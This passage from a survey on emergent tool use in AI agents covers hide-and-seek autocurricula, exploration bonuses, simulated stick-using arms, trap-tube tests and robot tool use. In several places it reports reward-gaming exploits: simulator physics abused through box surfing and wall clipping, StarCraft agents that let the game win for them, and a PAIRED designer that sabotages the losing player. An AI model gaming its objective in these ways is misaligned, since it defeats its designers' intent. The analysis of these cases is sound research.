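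At the beginning of training, seekers had no use for a ramp because there was no fort to climb into. They had no reason to surf on a box as long as they could take the ramp to the fort. In each case, the other team's last success made a tool worth learning about. A designer who wanted to reward these steps in order would have had to foresee all of them. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the work that its researchers had not known the arena allowed some of these strategies.

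The hiders and seekers received opposite rewards, so a flat score could mean that both teams were improving equally or that both had stopped improving. Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how often they locked them.

### Billions of steps and a large batch

In the standard version of the experiment, the agents reached the fourth strategy, locking the ramps away, after 132.3 million rounds, or 31.7 billion time steps. With parallel computing, this took 34 hours. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, a single arena running in real time would have needed about a hundred years. Box surfing appeared after roughly three times as much experience. By comparison, Stoytchev's robot had practised for one hour with each stick.

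The amount of experience per update also mattered. The program collects a batch of experience, adjusts the policy, discards the batch and collects another. The standard batch had 64,000 pieces of ten steps each. With 32,000 pieces, the agents took more hours to reach the fourth strategy but about the same number of rounds. With 16,000 or 8,000, they did not reach it in the rounds allowed, though they might have with more. A laboratory with less computing power could therefore have run the same game and concluded that competition does not lead to tool use.

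Competition between the teams was not enough by itself to produce all six strategies. When Baker and colleagues varied the scene less from one round to the next, fewer of the strategies appeared, and the hiders sometimes settled for something cruder, such as running away with a box as a shield. Some apparently minor rules also had large effects. The agents could need far more experience if the minimum number of elongated boxes was different, or if locks belonged to single agents instead of the whole team. Yet the agents still came to use tools in variants that differed more, with additional objects and other goals.

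### Counting, and predicting a random network

Baker and colleagues argue that competition will produce useful skills more reliably than intrinsic motivation as environments become more complex. They tested this by putting agents in the same arena without hide-and-seek and rewarding them for novelty in two ways.

In count-based exploration, the program counts how often the agent has visited each state and gives a larger reward for reaching rarely visited ones. The reward for the nth visit is usually 1/√n, as in SkiLD. The behavior this encourages depends on what counts as a state. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an arena has 400 floor squares and one box, and that the box and the agent can each face in 8 directions.

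| What the program counts | Possible states | States the agent can visit without moving the box |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the box | 400 | 1 |
| Position and direction of the box | 3,200 | 1 |
| The same, plus the agent's position | 1,280,000 | 400 |
| The same, plus the agent's direction | 10,240,000 | 3,200 |

In the first two rows, an agent that leaves the box alone earns less and less per step, down to a tenth of a point after a hundred steps. Pushing the box to a new square earns a full point. In the last row, the agent can collect 3,200 full points by walking around an untouched box.

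Random network distillation avoids the tally. It uses two neural networks that both receive the agent's observation. The first has random weights that never change, so its output is an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce that list, and its error is the reward:

reward = ‖ learned output − fixed random output ‖²

The second network copies the first well on observations like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so a large error means the agent has found something new. This reward does not grow just because a ball bounces unpredictably, as a curiosity bonus for wrong predictions about the future would, because the network has to predict a fixed function of the present observation. An endless supply of new-looking observations can still attract the agent.

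The count-based agents moved the boxes most when the program counted only the boxes' positions on the floor, less when it also counted their rotation and speed, and much less when it counted everything a hide-and-seek player observes. Agents trained with random network distillation, which also received the full observations, did not build purposefully either. The agents that moved boxes pushed them around with no obvious aim, whereas the hide-and-seek players built shelters.

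Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem in the video game *Pokémon Red*. A programmer, Whidden, rewarded an agent whenever the screen looked different enough from all earlier screens. The agent soon left the first house, but then it stayed in a part of the first town where water, flowers and passers-by kept moving on the screen. Whidden could see what the agent was looking at, and fixed this noisy-TV problem by raising the threshold for what counted as different. The agent then set off to explore the map. In a more complicated world, it may be harder to find out which detail is holding an agent's attention.

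The comparison in the arena supports Baker and colleagues' claim only in part. The agents that observed box positions, with or without rotation and speed, practised alone, while those with full observations shared the arena with up to two others, so the comparison changed more than the size of the state. Both methods also reward novelty, and neither uses learning progress or separate goals for each object, as Forestier and colleagues' programs did. The result does show that rewarding novelty alone works poorly in a scene with many moving parts. A hide-and-seek player observes just as many numbers, but only some differences between them matter in the game.

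### Five tests outside the game

A player that can build a fort might know something general about moving boxes, or it might know only how to win at hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues tested this by taking the trained policy and continuing to train it on five new tasks:

- The agent, fixed in place, watches boxes disappear to the left and right and has to say how many went each way.
- It has to find a box, lock it and return to where it started.
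- It has to lock four boxes in an order that it can find out only by trying.
- It has to bring boxes to marked places on the floor.
- It has to build a shelter around a cylinder that can't move.

"Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula" compares the hide-and-seek policy on five tasks with a policy pretrained using count-based exploration and one trained from scratch. The hide-and-seek policy learned faster than both and ended with a higher reward in three of the tasks, but the gains were modest. Building a shelter, the task that looks most like the game, was not one of the three.

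OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' skills are "entangled". The network that controls a hider has only had to place boxes in the preparation phase of a round, with teammates around and seekers about to start. It has no separate part for placing boxes that it could reuse in a new task, and further training used too few samples to extract one. Baker and colleagues suspect that the gains they saw came from reusing the network's way of perceiving objects, and that reusing skills is much harder.

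Still, the players' knowledge was broader than that of Forestier's simulated arm, which needed the stick to be in the same place every time. The hiders built forts from whatever boxes they were given, in rooms that were always new. Rearranging the scene, as animal researchers do with the trap tube, would not have exposed the limits of their knowledge, but changing the purpose did.

### Was box surfing a discovery?

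On one account, agents that began by moving at random worked out for themselves how boxes and ramps could be useful. Nobody rewarded them for touching an object, showed them a fort or wrote a routine for building one, so their tool use was emergent in all three senses of the word. On the other account, the designers had set up most of this tool use before the first round. They gave the agents a list of objects, a grab that can't fail, a lock that turns a loose box into a wall, and an arena with walls low enough to climb using the ramps.

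Box surfing is a good test of these accounts because it is the one strategy the designers can't have prepared for, since they didn't know it was possible. The agent also has to take a box to a distant ramp, climb, step across, and grab the box from above, and none of these steps earns a reward by itself. An agent that finds such a sequence is doing more than filling in a plan implicit in the scene.

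The agents can ride a box across the floor only because of a shortcut in the simulator. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, even when it isn't standing on the floor, and if it is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. A person who stands on a box and pulls at it can't move it this way, because every force on the box comes with an equal and opposite force on the person. A real robot that had learned this strategy would have the same problem.

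Agents exploited similar gaps in other versions of the arena. In one without boundaries, the hiders took an object as a shield and ran away indefinitely, so the researchers added walls and a penalty for leaving. Hiders also learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at a particular angle, which made it pass through the wall. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp.

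Dharna and colleagues group these cases with others in which the reward was right but the environment had a flaw, although the endless running falls somewhere between this group and flawed rewards. In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, agents that were supposed to learn to fight instead learned to walk out of the zone in which they had control. The game's built-in program then took over their units and won for them. Another agent, which practised inside a learned world model of the shooting game *Doom*, found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from ever firing, but this was useless in the real game. A robot that plans with a learned world model could exploit the model's errors in the same way if its planner searches hard enough.

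Exploits of this kind also occur in physical hardware. In 2002 the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an electronic circuit that would produce a steady rhythm, without the capacitors that such circuits normally need. The program instead produced a radio receiver, which used the tracks of the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit worked within the laws of physics, just as the seekers worked within the simulated physics of MuJoCo.

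So the surfing counts as a discovery about the agents' world, but it is weak evidence that the same training would find tools in a world without such gaps in its physics, where grasping is difficult and boxes tip over. The ramps are better evidence, since climbing a ramp to get over a wall would also work for a real body that could carry the ramp. The agents didn't need to distinguish surfing from climbing ramps, because both got them over walls, and they learned each when it began to increase their reward.

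Climbing a ramp is as debatable an example of tool use as the chimpanzee's use of boxes. The forts fit St. Amant and Horton's definition of tool use surprisingly well, because blocking a line of sight controls what others can find out.

### Attempts to repeat it

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment most closely in *SRL*, to show what their new training software could do. They used the same arena settings, network and learning algorithm as OpenAI. Their agents went through the first four strategies, from chasing to locking away the ramps, up to five times faster than in the original. Part of the gain came from faster computing, but their fastest set-up also needed less experience. They confirm that the game requires extremely large batches, for example 320,000 steps, the smallest size that had worked for OpenAI. None of the existing open-source systems they tried could handle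 training on this scale.

When the arena's floor area was doubled but each game lasted the same time, the agents took almost twice as long to learn to lock the ramps. Mei and colleagues halved that training time by using more than 15,000 processor cores. They do not report box surfing or the defence against it, so their replication covers only the four strategies that do not rely on a flaw in the simulator. The replication is also not fully independent, because Yi Wu is an author of both papers.

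Researchers now use a smaller version of the game to test new training methods. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, a 2023 paper, uses a single room with a door, two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp, and all players can observe everything. The agents again pass through four stages. Each object has one obvious use, so this version tests how fast a method learns more than whether agents can find a tool.

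Despite its title, *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) is only a loose replication. Its agents can fly, and it leaves out the ramps because flying makes them pointless. The agents learned two strategies, chasing and fort building. The hiders received a reward for every door or window they closed and trained through four levels of increasing difficulty. Without the levels, they only ran away for the 3.3 million steps of the comparison. The hiders therefore did not learn to close doors with props through competition alone.

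Kamal and colleagues also write that forts appeared after 2.3 million steps instead of OpenAI's 25 million. But OpenAI counted rounds of 240 steps each, so the two numbers can't be compared. In one of Kamal and colleagues' results, seekers that had learned to chase running hiders lost much of their reward as soon as they met hiders that could build, which illustrates how an autocurriculum applies pressure.

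### Players that start with knowledge of the world

In October 2026 the research group MirroS returned to the game in *AgentGarten*, with a hider and a seeker both controlled by a pretrained AI model. The model takes in images and writes short Python programs to move and to handle objects. The hider prepares the scene before the seeker takes its turn. Instead of a list of objects, each player gets only a first-person view, which another neural network draws from the simulator's geometry.

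These players learn by taking notes. After every five games, each side reviews its programs and what it saw, works out what went wrong, and adds short files to a "playbook" that it reads in later games. Hiders were building shelters out of panels by about game 20, and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by about game 50. In one game, a seeker jumped from the ramp and fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

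The report's summary compares its few rounds of practice with the millions that conventional reinforcement learning needed, but its main text rightly warns against reading the numbers as an efficiency ratio. OpenAI's agents started with random networks and had to learn that a box blocks a view. The pretrained model already had this knowledge from its training data, which quite possibly also included accounts of OpenAI's widely publicised experiment. It still had to learn how to carry out a known idea with these controls and views. The evidence for the shelters and ramps also comes from one recorded run.

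The 2019 agents started with little knowledge of tools but had very convenient ways to sense and handle objects. The 2026 players had the harder task of working from images, though they already knew much of what there was to discover.

### From opponents to designers of problems

An autocurriculum based on opposing rewards has a built-in weakness because each team does best when it gives the other a problem with no solution. Once the hiders learned to lock every ramp and box, the seekers had nothing left to use, and no further strategies appeared.

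Later researchers have therefore often replaced the opponent with a program that designs problems, and that program needs its own reward. PAIRED, an influential 2020 method, trains two players together with a designer. The designer's reward is the difference between the players' scores, so it should look for levels that one player can solve and the other can't yet. It gets no reward for an impossible level, because both players fail. Dharna and colleagues report that when PAIRED's inventors tried it on a simulated body whose joints the designer could make stiffer, the designer apparently learned to tell the two players apart and applied stronger forces to the one that was supposed to lose. This widened the gap between the players' scores, which increased the designer's reward, but training failed.

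Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, brought the idea to robot arms in November 2026. One AI model writes a program that controls the arm, and a second reads this program, looks for a weakness and changes the scene to expose it, for example by moving an object while the arm is already on its way. The first model then repairs the program. The second earns

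(1 − s₀) × max(0, s₁ − s₀)

where s₀ is the program's success rate in the changed scene before the repair and s₁ is its success rate two rounds of repairs later. If the rate goes from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A scene that stays impossible earns 0, and so does one that was easy from the start. Unlike a hider, the designer of problems gains only if the other side eventually solves them.

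With an adversary of this kind, the programs of three existing systems succeeded 14 to 20% more often in unfamiliar variations of simulated table-top tasks. When the second model instead proposed related tasks to learn from, programs refined only in simulation worked on a real robot arm in 92.5% of trials on four new tasks, while the original system failed every time. The tasks consisted of finding, grasping and placing things, so the results are evidence that an adversary makes manipulation more robust, but they don't show that it leads to tool use.

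Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, have a model watch videos of the agents and choose their next task. In one *StarCraft* battle the agents had never won, but the video showed that they gained the upper hand and then panicked. The model kept them on the same task, and they went on to win about 80% of the time. The win rate alone would have given no reason to continue. The same approach could in principle detect that a robot had placed a ramp correctly but failed to climb it, though Pantè and colleagues did not test it on physical objects.

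*Kinetix* (2024) has no opponent and instead generates random physical problems in a two-dimensional simulator that runs fast enough for billions of interactions. An agent trained on these problems could solve many that people had designed by hand, without having practised them. Random problems avoid the dead end that the hiders created with their locks, but they also remove the seekers' original reason to try a ramp, which was that the hiders had just blocked their way with a wall.

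## Simulated stick users and tests of what they understood

The hide-and-seek players could hold a box by pressing a button, so they never had to learn to grip anything. Using a stick is harder, because the agent has to close its gripper around the handle and then keep the far end behind the object while dragging it. Nguyen and Choe (2020), in *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use*, trained a simulated arm to do this with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without an opponent or a curiosity bonus. The arm succeeded about half the time and found several ways of using a stick that surprised its designers. This doesn't show whether it also learned that a stick moves other objects, and the best methods for testing that come from experiments on monkeys and apes.

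### Paying for each step towards the stick

The arm has three joints and a gripper and moves in a flat rectangular arena. A small object lies beyond the gripper's reach, and the arm has to drag it to the bottom edge. In each attempt, one tool shaped like a T, an L or an I lies at a random place within reach. The agent receives the last four camera images, each 55 by 48 pixels, and the angles and speeds of its joints. Unlike most of the agents described so far, it gets no list of objects. An attempt lasts at most 500 time steps, or five simulated seconds.

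The program that computed the reward, however, knew exactly where the gripper, the tool and the object were. It paid the arm according to how far it had got:

| What the arm has achieved | Reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Up to 0.125 per step, more the closer the gripper is to the handle |
| Gripper at the handle | 0.125 per step |
| Gripper holding the handle | Up to 1.5 per step, more the closer the tool's far end is to the object |
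| Far end of the held tool at the object | Up to 3 per step |
| Object at the bottom edge | 300 once, plus 3 for every step left |

Nguyen and Choe rewarded the arm for reaching the tool, and rewarded it more for holding the tool and bringing it to the object. They describe this as minimal guidance, and it is much less guidance than a programmed grasp. But it removes the difficulty of learning from a sparse reward, because the rewards indicate which object matters, where to hold it and what to do next. The tool use was emergent only in the sense that nobody demonstrated or programmed it.

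The amounts are well chosen in one respect, because finishing earns more than waiting. An arm that earns 3 per step for holding the tool against the object might otherwise learn never to finish. If it finishes at step 281, it gets 300 + 3 × 219 = 957, while waiting for the remaining 219 steps would earn at most 657.

### Hooking, sweeping, hitting and throwing

Each of five training sessions ran for 19,000 attempts, which typically took a week of computing. Nguyen and Choe then tested the trained agent 100 times with each tool.

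| Tool | Success rate | Average length of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| T | 62% | 281 steps |
| L | 50% | 303 steps |
| I | 45% | 375 steps |

The T has a hook on both sides, the L on one side and the I on neither, so the order is no surprise. With only 100 attempts each, the gap between the L and the I could easily be due to chance, though the I was clearly slower.

The researchers sorted the successful attempts by eye. With the T, the arm usually hooked the object and dragged it down. It did the same with the L if the tip pointed towards the object. If the tip pointed away, the arm either wiped the object down with the shaft, as it would with an I, or carried the tool round to the other side and hooked the object from there. It usually took the detour when the object lay in the upper half of the arena, where the object had far to travel and could slip off a bare shaft on the way. When the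 object lay lower down, it usually used the shaft. The detour accounted for 60% of these 20 attempts according to the breakdown by position, although one sentence in the paper reverses the two shares.

With the I, 32 of the 45 successes were wide sweeps, in which the arm reached well past the object before swinging back. In another five, the arm batted the object with the tip, usually when the object was already low. The arm also threw the I at the object five times and the L once. Nguyen and Choe point out that the final reward did not require the arm to be holding anything when the object arrived. Yoo (2018), in *Sensorimotor Aspects of Brain Function*, describes an earlier version of the task that counted the object's arrival only if the gripper still held the tool, so a throw would not have qualified. The throws may not have been a strategy, as the researchers suspect that some happened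 when the grip was weak and the arm was about to lose the tool anyway.

In most failures, the gripper approached the handle from a bad angle and nudged the tool out of reach. In others, the arm pushed the object away with the tool, then moved erratically or stopped until time ran out.

The agent therefore responds to the shape of the tool and the position of the object, which is more than Forestier's simulated arm could do with its stored movements. But it had practised with all three shapes, with training split equally between the T, the I and each of the two directions of the L. Its techniques could be separate habits, each tied to a familiar picture. Nguyen and Choe expected the agent to cope with a new tool shape, but left testing this for later work.

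### What a payment for the stick changes

Earlier experiments from Choe's laboratory suggest how much rewarding an agent for picking up a tool matters. Yoo describes a two-jointed arm controlled by small neural networks that were evolved rather than trained. In each of 120 generations, a program scored 100 networks on 100 reaching attempts each, kept the better ones, and recombined and mutated them. Half the targets lay beyond the hand's reach, and a stick attached itself to the hand on contact. When the score counted only closeness to the target, speed or both, the best networks reached 18 to 32% of the distant targets, which they could do only with the stick. When the score also counted how often the arm picked up the stick, they reached 90 to 94%. Stick use thus appeared without the pickup reward, but was about three to five times as common with it. Networks scored on closeness and pickup,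 but not on speed, usually fetched the stick even when the bare hand could reach the target.

Where the tools are placed can matter as much as the score. Reams and Choe (2017), in *Emergence of Tool Construction in an Articulated Limb*, gave a similar arm two sticks that joined end to end when it touched one while holding the other. A longer arm can't reach things close to its shoulder, so picking up the wrong stick first could put the other out of reach. Networks bred where the order never mattered seem to have adopted the rule of always collecting both sticks. Networks bred in one arrangement with the sticks further from the shoulder chose the correct first stick more often than chance and did best on every test, although all the networks were bred using the same score.

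### Monkeys, chimpanzees and a tube with a trap

The trap-tube task, in which an animal has to push food out of a tube with a stick without dropping it into a trap underneath, exposes habits of this kind. In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (1994), Visalberghi and Limongelli gave this task to four capuchins that could already push food out of a tube with no trap. After 140 trials, three were still at chance. The fourth had succeeded in 95% of the last 60 trials, but further tests showed that it was using a rule about distance rather than understanding the trap.

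Such a rule might be "insert the stick at the end farther from the food". In an example with invented numbers, the tube is 60 cm long, the trap is in the middle and the food is 24 cm from the left end. The right end is farther from the food, and pushing from there moves the food left, away from the trap. The rule works for every position of the food as long as the trap stays in the middle. But if the trap is 45 cm from the left end and the food is 38 cm from it, the left end is farther from the food, and pushing from there moves the food into the trap.

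Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found that two chimpanzees did far better than chance and chose the correct end before they started pushing, while the others never rose far above chance. A second experiment ruled out the possibility that the two successful chimpanzees were following a rule based on distance. The researchers therefore favoured the explanation that these two understood how pushing the stick led to the result.

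Another control is to turn the tube upside down, so that the trap sits harmlessly on top. According to Wenke and colleagues, most capuchins, chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows that had learned the task kept avoiding the trap, which suggests that they had learned what to avoid from how it looked. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap and so has no reason to stop. Adult humans also showed an unnecessary preference for one end of the tube when Silva, Page and Silva gave them trap-tube problems in *Methodological–conceptual problems in the study of chimpanzees' folk physics*. *Decision-making flexibility in New Caledonian crows, young children and adult humans* cites people's trouble with the inverted tube as a reason not to call one species worse than another until both have taken the same test.

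### The trap tube as a learning environment

Wenke and colleagues rebuilt the task in a 12 by 12 grid, and their results with a single, unchanging layout appear at the start. The food sits in one cell, with sections of tube on two opposite sides and a trap and an exit on the other two. The agent can't enter any of these cells, but the food can pass through the exit, so the agent has to use the tool to free the food and then reach it.

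They took their tests from the psychologists Amanda Seed, Daniel Hanus and Josep Call, who distinguished three increasingly abstract kinds of knowledge in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (2011). In the grid, these became three ways of altering the task:

- **Perceptual:** the tool, tube, trap, exit, food and agent change position, and some also change size or orientation.
- **Structural:** the tool, tube, trap, exit and floor get new colours. The agent can no longer recognise the trap by sight, so it has to find out what each thing does and remember it for the rest of the attempt.
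- **Symbolic:** the tool swaps its properties with another object, so the thing that behaves like a tool may look like a trap.

After the agents trained on a single layout failed these tests, Wenke and colleagues trained new ones on a mixture of all three changes for up to 512,000 attempts. They then tested the new agents on each change and each combination of changes. The table shows the average share of tasks solved over five runs, measured at the point in training when the agents did best overall.

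| What varied | Without curiosity bonus | With curiosity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Layout (perceptual) | 0% | 2% |
| Colours (structural) | 0% | 0% |
| Identity of the tool (symbolic) | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| Layout and colours | 0% | 0% |
| Layout and identity | 7% | 29.7% |
| Colours and identity | 19.4% | 33.1% |
| All three | 4.4% | 24.4% |

Strangely, the most abstract change produced the best scores, and adding it to the other two made them easier. It would be a mistake to credit the agents with symbolic reasoning.

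If the swap includes the objects' positions, the tool can end up as one wall of the tube, and the agent may only need to pull it away to reach the food. Some swaps may exchange the tool with itself, leaving the original task unchanged. The zero scores are easier to interpret. Even after training on varied colours, no agent learned to test an unfamiliar object and act on the result within the same attempt. Wenke and colleagues expect that the same algorithm would solve their tasks with enough computing power.

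### Which result would show that an agent knows the coupling

In the unchanging version of the grid, a memorised list of moves is enough for a perfect score. The list would contain no information about tools, food or the link between them. Varying the starting positions rules out such a list, but the agent may still have learned only which action suits which picture. To find out whether it has learned that the stick moves the ball, one has to change the link itself, or what the agent is supposed to do with it:

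| Change | An agent with a habit | An agent that knows the coupling |
|---|---|---|
| The stick has a new colour | May not reach for it | Uses it after a touch or two |
| The stick looks the same but is too soft to push the ball | Keeps sweeping | Soon stops using it |
| The ball has to go away from the robot, not towards it | Pulls it closer | Pushes it with the same stick |

Passing a changed task is weak evidence of understanding if the agent has practised the change, because the task is then one it was trained on. The number of attempts also matters. Stoytchev's robot stopped trying to use a missing hook after a few failures because it kept a record of what each movement did to the puck. This record gave it limited knowledge of the coupling, tied to the movements it had tried.

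Passing such tests may still not satisfy an animal researcher. Torresan and Baltieri describe a stricter standard, by which an animal understands a cause only if it can perceive or assume some force that connects the cause to its effect. They also describe an experiment on the difference between seeing and doing, in which rats learned that a light led to both a noise and food. When the rats later heard the noise alone, they searched for food, but less eagerly if they had made the noise themselves by pressing a lever. One explanation is that they knew their own action had caused the noise, so it was no sign of the light or the food. An agent that had only learned that balls tend to move when sticks are near them would fail an equivalent test, because it would expect a ball to move when somebody laid a stick beside it.

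But an object's appearance can also be a good guide to its function. Seed, Hanus and Call point out that an animal could behave almost as if it understood physics if evolution had prepared it to notice the features that usually go with an object's function. A designer can prepare an agent in the same way by choosing its inputs or training scenes.

Looking inside the network doesn't easily settle whether it understands the stick, either. In one of Yoo's evolved controllers, groups of neurons changed their activity when the arm turned towards the stick, picked it up, turned towards the target and reached it. This pattern fits a four-stage habit as well as it fits a controller that knows what the stick is for. Networks with loops in their wiring, which can retain traces of earlier events, reached about 81% of all targets, compared with 53% for networks without loops. Some memory of earlier events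 therefore helped, but a controller could remember picking up the stick without knowing what the stick will do.

### Robot hands and unfamiliar hammers

By 2026, researchers were testing trained policies on new tools in the real world. *SimToolReal* (Kedia, Lum and colleagues, 2026) used a robot arm and five-fingered hand with 29 joints in total. A single policy trained in simulation on a large variety of objects, each made of a handle and a head, with random sizes and weights. It learned to pick them up and move them through random sequences of positions and orientations, and was rewarded for grasping and for progress towards each goal. It received the tool's position and orientation, a rough box around the handle and the next goal. It also had a memory, so it could adjust to a tool's weight while handling it.

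The policy then controlled the real robot without further training in 120 attempts with 12 tools it had never encountered, including hammers, markers, brushes and screwdrivers. For each of 24 tasks, a program extracted the tool's path from a video of a person doing the task, and the robot tried to move its tool along the same path. It did best with erasers, which it only had to slide, and worst with screwdrivers, which it had to turn in its fingers and keep spinning. It also struggled with thin and heavy tools. The camera system lost track of the tool in 44% of failures, and the robot dropped the tool in 35%. The reported 37% advantage over older methods comes from tests with a single brush.

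In simulation, Kedia and colleagues also trained six specialist policies, each on one tool and one path. The specialists did as well as the general policy on their own tasks. Given a new path, they typically did little more than lift the tool, and they did even worse with a different tool of the same kind, such as a blue brush instead of a red one. As in the gridworld, success on the trained task was a poor predictor of success on the next one. The general policy maintained its performance in both cases, and its scores on simulated copies of the real tools rose steadily as it got better at moving random objects.

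The policy only works with rigid tools, because a tool's position and orientation don't show whether, for example, a pair of scissors is open. *Mana* (2026) trained a policy for tools with moving parts entirely on simulated data. It reports that the policy picked up and operated tongs, pliers, syringes and clothespins with a real robot hand at high success rates, using forces of 3 to 7 newtons.

Kedia and colleagues' policy is good evidence that a machine can learn the coupling between hand and tool in a form that carries over to new tools. The work does not test the coupling between tool and target, because the policy does not receive the nail's position and its score is the share of goal positions that the tool reached to within 2 cm. The policy could therefore get a perfect score by moving the hammer as the video shows and still miss the nail. The path it follows came from a person who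 knew what the hammer was for.

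## A robot that predicts what one object will do to another

Kedia and colleagues' robot hand followed a path that a person had shown on video. A robot could find such a path on its own if it could predict what each possible movement of a tool would do to the target. In *Improvisation through Physical Understanding*, Xie, Ebert and colleagues (2019) gave a real robot arm this ability, using a method they call guided visual foresight. The arm could sweep rubbish aside with tools it had never encountered, and in one test, when it had no proper tool, it used a water bottle.

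### Predicting the next image

The arm has an ordinary webcam, and its world model is a neural network that predicts camera images. The network receives the current image and a proposed movement of the gripper. For each pixel in the next image, it predicts which place in the current image the colour will come from. In a scene with a brush and some crumbs, the gripper's pixels shift while most of the image stays the same. If the gripper is holding the brush, the brush's pixels should shift too, as should those of any crumb the brush touches. The network can forecast a sequence of images by taking its own prediction and the next movement as input.

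A person sets the goal by clicking on an object in the image and then on the place where it should end up. The program starts with a probability of 1 that the clicked pixel is where the person clicked, and shifts this probability along with the predicted images. For every future moment, it thus has an estimate of where the crumb might be. It scores a plan by

cost = sum over all time steps of the expected distance between the pixel and its goal

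If the network gives a 70% chance that the crumb will be at its goal and a 30% chance that it will still be 20 pixels away, the program scores that time step as 6 pixels, the crumb's expected distance from its goal. When the person clicks on several objects, the program adds up their scores.

Like Nguyen and Choe's simulated arm, the robot gets no list of objects. The clicks identify the target, but as Xie (2019) points out in *Robots that learn to use improvised tools*, they don't specify which tool to use or how to use it.

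### Choosing a movement

The robot plans in four steps:

1. The program draws 100 sequences of 21 small movements.
2. The world model predicts the images that each sequence would lead to, and the program calculates the costs.
3. The program takes the cheapest sequences, works out their average and spread, and draws 100 new sequences from around that average. It does three rounds in all.
4. The robot carries out the cheapest sequence, and plans again after several movements.

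The result depends heavily on the first 100 sequences. They come from a second network, the action proposal model, which Xie and colleagues trained on human demonstrations. Given the starting image and the arm's position, but not the goal, it produces a range of movements that a demonstrator might have made in that scene, such as gripping the brush and sweeping left or right. The world model then predicts which of these movements would bring the crumbs to the right place.

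### Where the data came from

The world model learned from about 24,000 recorded attempts:

| Source | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random movements from an earlier public dataset | 16,000 | 67% |
| Random movements with tools on the table | 5,052 | 21% |
| Movements drawn from the action proposal model | 1,754 | 7% |
| Human demonstrations | 1,200 | 5% |

In each of the 1,200 demonstrations, a person guided the robot's arm by hand to pick up one of twenty tools and sweep a pile of small objects. Each demonstration lasted about five or six seconds, so together they contain at most two hours of movement.

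The designers also built in a reflex that closes the gripper whenever the wrist comes close enough to the table. They compare it to a baby's grasp reflex. With it, about 20% of random attempts included some kind of grasp, many more than without it. Because the reflex controlled when the gripper closed, the robot only had to discover where to close it.

Even so, the world model trained on random data very often predicted that the gripper would pick up a tool as soon as it came near, even when the gripper was in the wrong position. In one example, a model trained without demonstrations or proposed movements predicted a successful grasp, but the real gripper picked up nothing. Xie and colleagues don't analyse the cause, but a likely one is that random movements rarely bring the gripper close to the right spot on a handle, so the network has few examples of the small differences between a grasp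 and a miss.

Planning makes such errors worse because the planner looks for the plan with the best predicted result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of the 100 sequences approach the brush but only two would grip it. If the model predicts a grasp for all ten, the planner can't tell them apart and has an 80% chance of picking one that fails. To correct the model's errors, the researchers had the robot carry out movements drawn from the proposal model, so that it reached for tools roughly as a person would, and record what happened. Xie explains that the robot needed to learn how small mistakes, such as a slightly imperfect grasp, affect what follows.

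### Results on twenty tasks

Xie and colleagues tested the robot on ten tasks with tools from the demonstrations and ten with new tools, some of which were not conventional tools. In each task, the robot had to pick up the tool and use it to sweep, scrape or wipe objects to the marked places. They compared the robot with three alternatives. The first used the same planner and proposals but a world model trained only on random movements. The second used the full world model but drew its first sequences at random. The third had no world model and imitated the demonstrations, using a picture of the goal.

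The table gives the average final distance, in centimetres, between the objects and their goals, calculated from the results for each task.

| Method | Familiar tools | New tools | Tasks finished within 5 cm, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided visual foresight | 6.4 | 5.6 | 11 |
| World model trained on random data only | 12.8 | 11.4 | 2 |
| Planning from random first sequences | 15.5 | 13.0 | 1 |
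| Imitation alone | 17.0 | 14.1 | 1 |

The full method was clearly better than the others, and it coped with new tools about as well as with familiar ones, although the two sets of tasks differed, so their results are not strictly comparable. However, it was far from reliable, and in 9 of the 20 tasks the objects ended up 8 cm or more from their goals. In one task with a new tool, all four methods finished exactly 10 cm away, presumably because none of them moved the objects. Xie and colleagues don't report success rates or say how many attempts they made at each task.

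In individual recordings, the robot wiped a plate with a sponge and pushed rubbish to the edge of a cutting board with a knife, although it hadn't practised with either tool. When the researchers confined the arm to a small area, it pulled a cylinder towards itself with an L-shaped hook, much like the robot with the stick and the ball. In *A robot has figured out how to use tools* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Sergey Levine, one of the researchers, called the uses it found for objects that aren't tools "a little bit surprising".

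### Leaving the tool on the table

Xie and colleagues also tested whether the robot would ignore a tool it didn't need. They set up two almost identical scenes with a hook. The robot used the hook when it had to move two objects at once, but pushed the object with its gripper when it had to move only one.

The program can make this choice because its cost formula adds up the distance at every time step, so time spent fetching a tool raises the total. Suppose each object starts 10 cm from its goal and moves 1 cm per step once the robot starts pushing. The bare gripper needs 3 steps to reach an object, while fetching the hook first takes 8. The hook moves both objects together, but the gripper has time to move only one.

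| Task | Cost with the gripper | Cost with the hook |
|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 75 | 125 |
| Move two objects | 285 | 250 |

The researchers didn't have to program a rule for when tools are worthwhile. But for this test, they drew half of the first 100 sequences at random and the rest from the proposal model, so that the planner would consider plans without a tool. Almost every demonstration involved a tool, so a planner that started only from the proposals might have reached for the hook in both scenes. The evidence also comes from only one pair of scenes.

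### What the demonstrations replaced

The comparison with random first sequences is the most informative about exploration. That version had the same world model as the full method, including what the network had learned from demonstrations about how brushes affect crumbs, but it generally failed because the planner hardly ever produced a movement that picked up the tool.

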